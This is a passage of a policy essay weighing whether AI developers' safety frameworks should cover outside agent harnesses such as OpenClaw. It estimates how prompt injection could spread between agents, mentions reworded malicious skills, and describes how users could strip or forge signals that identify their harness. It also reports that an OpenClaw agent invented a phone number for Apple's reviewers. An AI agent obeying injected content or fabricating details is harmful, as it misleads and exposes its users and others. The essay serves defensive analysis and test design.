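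Like a disease, such an attack grows only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. In OpenAI's August tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, each compromised agent would have to get the message to at least 27 others for the attack to grow, which is easy on a busy network but hard through private email. On Moltbook, 93% of posts received no response, according to an analysis by Jing Wang that De Mooy cites, though an agent can obey a post without replying.

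The Next Web reported 3.2 million OpenClaw users in May. A single incident would reach SB 53's $1 billion threshold if it cost them an average of about $310 each. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars, and even $100 billion would require an average loss of more than $31,000 per user. Theft from OpenClaw users could therefore conceivably count as a catastrophe under California law, but it would hardly meet OpenAI's definition unless the attacker turned the agents against other targets.

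The best objection is that nothing like this has happened in public. The injections Tran describes on Moltbook tried to make agents upvote posts, follow accounts or call other services. OpenClaw's owners use different models and settings, so one message would not work equally well on all their agents. Anthropic wrote in March that most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents, although it expected this to change. But developers wrote their frameworks for harms that have not yet occurred, so the lack of disasters doesn't settle whether the frameworks should cover these agents.

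An experiment could help decide whether safety frameworks should cover agents built by outsiders. Researchers could connect several hundred OpenClaw agents in a closed network, with realistic permissions and a mix of models, plant one malicious message, and count how many other agents each compromised agent infects. Tran calls for tests of roughly this kind. An average well above one under default settings would support extending the frameworks, while an average below one, even against attackers who adapt, would support leaving them unchanged.

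### Whether a harness adds ability or only exposure

A developer's tests may understate what a model can do if OpenClaw makes the model more capable of dangerous acts. If OpenClaw only gives the model access to more people and data, the tests remain accurate but cover too little.

Most measurements suggest that harnesses add little ability. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own harnesses, one of which is a very simple loop. Neither product enabled Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 to complete longer tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that switching harnesses changed a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points, although tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

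*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a larger effect. On a test of mobile programming, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The test had only 50 tasks, however, so the model solved one task in the first harness and six in the second.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a nearly standard installation of OpenClaw, running Claude Opus 4.6, could build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, though a person had to intervene once, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. Development cost $25 in tokens, and almost all the rest of the $1,000 bill went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The test shows that a free harness and a commercially available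 model could already carry out a long task involving outside companies. It doesn't show how much OpenClaw contributed, because the team did not repeat the task in another harness.

The best reason to think OpenClaw might add risks beyond those of the underlying model is that it can change. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that such an agent can install new skills or modify its own code. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* put the number of published skills at over 13,700 in March, far more than any developer could test in combination.

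However, developers already test their models with capable tools. If a company's own harness is at least as good as OpenClaw, testing again with OpenClaw will find no extra ability. The evidence so far favours this view, so the case for extending frameworks is stronger if it rests on exposure, meaning how many people can use a capability and how often. Exposure is already relevant to Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which refers to additional expected harm, and that harm depends partly on exposure.

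A developer could settle the question by running its existing cyberattack tests on the same model in its own harness and in OpenClaw with popular skills installed. Both setups would need equal budgets and enough repetitions to rule out luck. If the model completed attacks in OpenClaw that it failed in the developer's harness, the published results would be too low.

### Detecting and restricting a harness without reading private data

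Developers can already recognise much of OpenClaw's traffic, as Anthropic did when it blocked subscription logins. They could also automatically scan each request for OpenClaw's standing instructions and tool descriptions, without any employee reading the user's email.

It is harder to learn how the owner has configured the agent, because the request doesn't reliably show whether a sandbox is on or who approves commands. OpenClaw could send a signed statement of its version and settings with each login. The project already signs its releases, and Codex could perhaps check some settings itself when the agent uses an OpenAI model. Many of NIST's respondents want agents to carry verifiable credentials. Wallsten and Lam warn that the company whose design became the standard would gain a lasting advantage.

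The best objection to relying on such signals is that anyone can edit open-source code. A user could remove the identifying text or forge the statement, and a service that passes on requests from many customers would hide these signals further. The developer would therefore mostly catch honest people, and it would also flag some accounts by mistake. If 5% of 10,000 accounts ran OpenClaw, and a filter found 95% of those but wrongly flagged 2% of the others, it would flag 475 accounts correctly and 190 incorrectly, so more than a quarter of the flagged accounts would not be running OpenClaw.

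A developer restricting access can be fairly precise in refusing subscription logins to one program, but suspending an API key may also shut down a company's other software.

A blind trial would show how much a model developer can learn about an outside agent from its requests. Volunteers would run OpenClaw and other agents with various settings, and the developer would try to identify the agents and settings from the fixed text and technical details of each request, with personal content removed. If the developer could recognise the harness but not the sandbox setting, a rule about settings would need the OpenClaw project's cooperation.

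### Whether restrictions would push users to weaker models

Steinberger warns users against cheap and local models because weak ones are "very gullible" and easy to prompt inject. This is a problem for any developer that wants to reduce risk by cutting off OpenClaw, because users can keep the agent, with all its files and passwords, and connect it to a model that is easier to trick.

Forrester's analyst switched after Anthropic's April cutoff, and Axios reported that other users were exploring local models. No one has published how many people moved their agents away from Claude.

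NVIDIA's *How Do I Make Sure My Claw or Long‑Running Agent Is Secure* (2026) recommends local models. It addresses a different danger from the one that concerns Steinberger, so their advice seems to conflict. A local model keeps the owner's data away from the model company, but it doesn't stop a deceived agent from sending the data to a thief. NVIDIA also tells owners to put the agent in a sandbox, which helps prevent such theft.

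There are good reasons to doubt that substitution would cancel the benefit of a restriction. A patient attacker can deceive strong models too, as Zhang and colleagues showed with their reworded skills. A more capable model can also do more damage once deceived, as Steinberger agreed when Fridman raised the point. The kind of restriction also matters. Unlike Anthropic's cutoff, a rule that only required a sandbox would not raise the price, though it might make the agent less useful.

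A rough calculation shows how many users could leave before such a rule did more harm than good. Take the risk of an agent without a sandbox as 1, and assume that the sandbox halves it. In the tests by Wang, Gao and colleagues, a quarter more attacks on OpenClaw succeeded with Kimi K2.5 than with GPT-5.4 mini, so assume that a user who switches to avoid the rule has a risk of 1.25. If *q* is the share of users who switch, the average risk is

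0.5 × (1 − *q*) + 1.25 × *q*

This stays below 1 as long as fewer than two-thirds of users switch. If the replacement model were three times as risky as the original, the limit would fall to one-fifth. Test success rates are only a stand-in for real risk, and the effect of the sandbox is a guess, but the argument depends on numbers that no one has collected.

Developers could collect the data by announcing a sandbox requirement for a randomly chosen group of consenting subscribers and tracking what they did with their agents. If few subscribers left, or if those who left had no more incidents than before, Steinberger's warning would be a weak argument against restrictions.

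### A review triggered by the number of users

A safety framework could cover outside harnesses in many ways. For example, it could require a developer to review any outside harness once 50,000 of the developer's customer accounts used it in a month. No one appears to have proposed exactly this, so the details are illustrative.

The proposed review resembles how Anthropic releases its own agents. Anthropic first gave Claude in Chrome, which operates a web browser, to about a thousand subscribers, and used what it learned to improve the safeguards before expanding access. OpenClaw had no such trial, and the review would partly make up for that.

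Each developer would count the accounts that call its models through the harness. GitHub stars and agent counts would be useless measures, since Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people. In April The Next Web cited an estimate of 135,000 running OpenClaw instances. If each had its own account, the review would have started once 37% of them used one developer's models. A government body such as CAISI could add up the developers' totals to catch a harness whose users were spread among several companies. It should count close copies of the code together, or a popular harness could escape review by being split into several brands.

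Even a monthly count might be too slow. OpenClaw went viral in January, and the project patched its best-known vulnerability before the month ended. A sudden rise in weekly use should therefore trigger a shorter check.

*ClawSafety* (2026) tested five models in one fixed version of OpenClaw, then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two other harnesses, including NVIDIA's sandboxed NemoClaw. This design helps separate the effect of the model from that of the program around it. A review could use the same approach for four kinds of test.

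| Test | Comparison | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's existing tests for dangerous abilities | The same model in the developer's own harness | Reassess the model under the framework |
| Prompt injection by attackers who keep rewording | Default settings and the sandbox | Require the sandbox for subscription logins |
| Ordinary tasks with no attacker | Repeated runs of the same task | Retrain the model and report the problem to the project |
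| One long task using real services | The agent's log and what its user asked for | Warn users and share the log with the project |

The third test matters because agents also fail without an attacker. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* describes a study of 14 models in which agents behaved inconsistently between runs and failed after minor changes to the input. Its twelve measures of reliability could be used for this test.

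A large developer could afford the work. Running the 205 attacks of Wang, Gao and colleagues five times in each of three configurations would take 3,075 runs, and the App Store experiment cost about $1,000. The developer should pay because smaller groups may not be able to. ACT, an association of app makers, warned in the NIST filings that rules written with huge companies in mind could shut out small ones, and a volunteer project would be in an even worse position.

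The model developer would first report its findings privately to the harness's maintainers and offer fixes, as Anthropic did for OpenClaw's caching. It could then accept subscription logins only from patched versions with the sandbox turned on. Requiring approval for every action would be less reliable, because people who see hundreds of prompts begin to click through them, according to Anthropic's filing. The developer would suspend accounts only as a last resort, with notice and a chance to appeal. It could not change OpenClaw's defaults.

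A developer that reviews outsiders' agents would also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic could use a safety review to justify excluding a rival, while OpenAI might be tempted to judge Steinberger's project too leniently. An outside tester should therefore run the same tests on the outsider's agent and the developer's own agents, and publish both sets of results.

Such a review in February 2026 would have found little new about OpenClaw's sandbox, which was already documented as off. It would have been useful for the conditions it attached to the login. OpenAI was starting to welcome OpenClaw users that month, so a sandbox requirement would have reached many new users as they set up their agents. The requirement would have done much less about malicious skills or Moltbook's exposed database.

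When people download an open-weight model and run it at home, its developer can't count them or cut off their access. The developer could test the model in popular harnesses before release and publish the results, but it couldn't enforce any conditions afterwards. Online services that host open-weight models could enforce conditions through customer accounts, though customers could move to another host. For an agent that runs entirely at home, the most useful safeguard is one that comes with the software, as in NemoClaw. OpenClaw's maintainers could protect many more of these users by turning the sandbox on by default.
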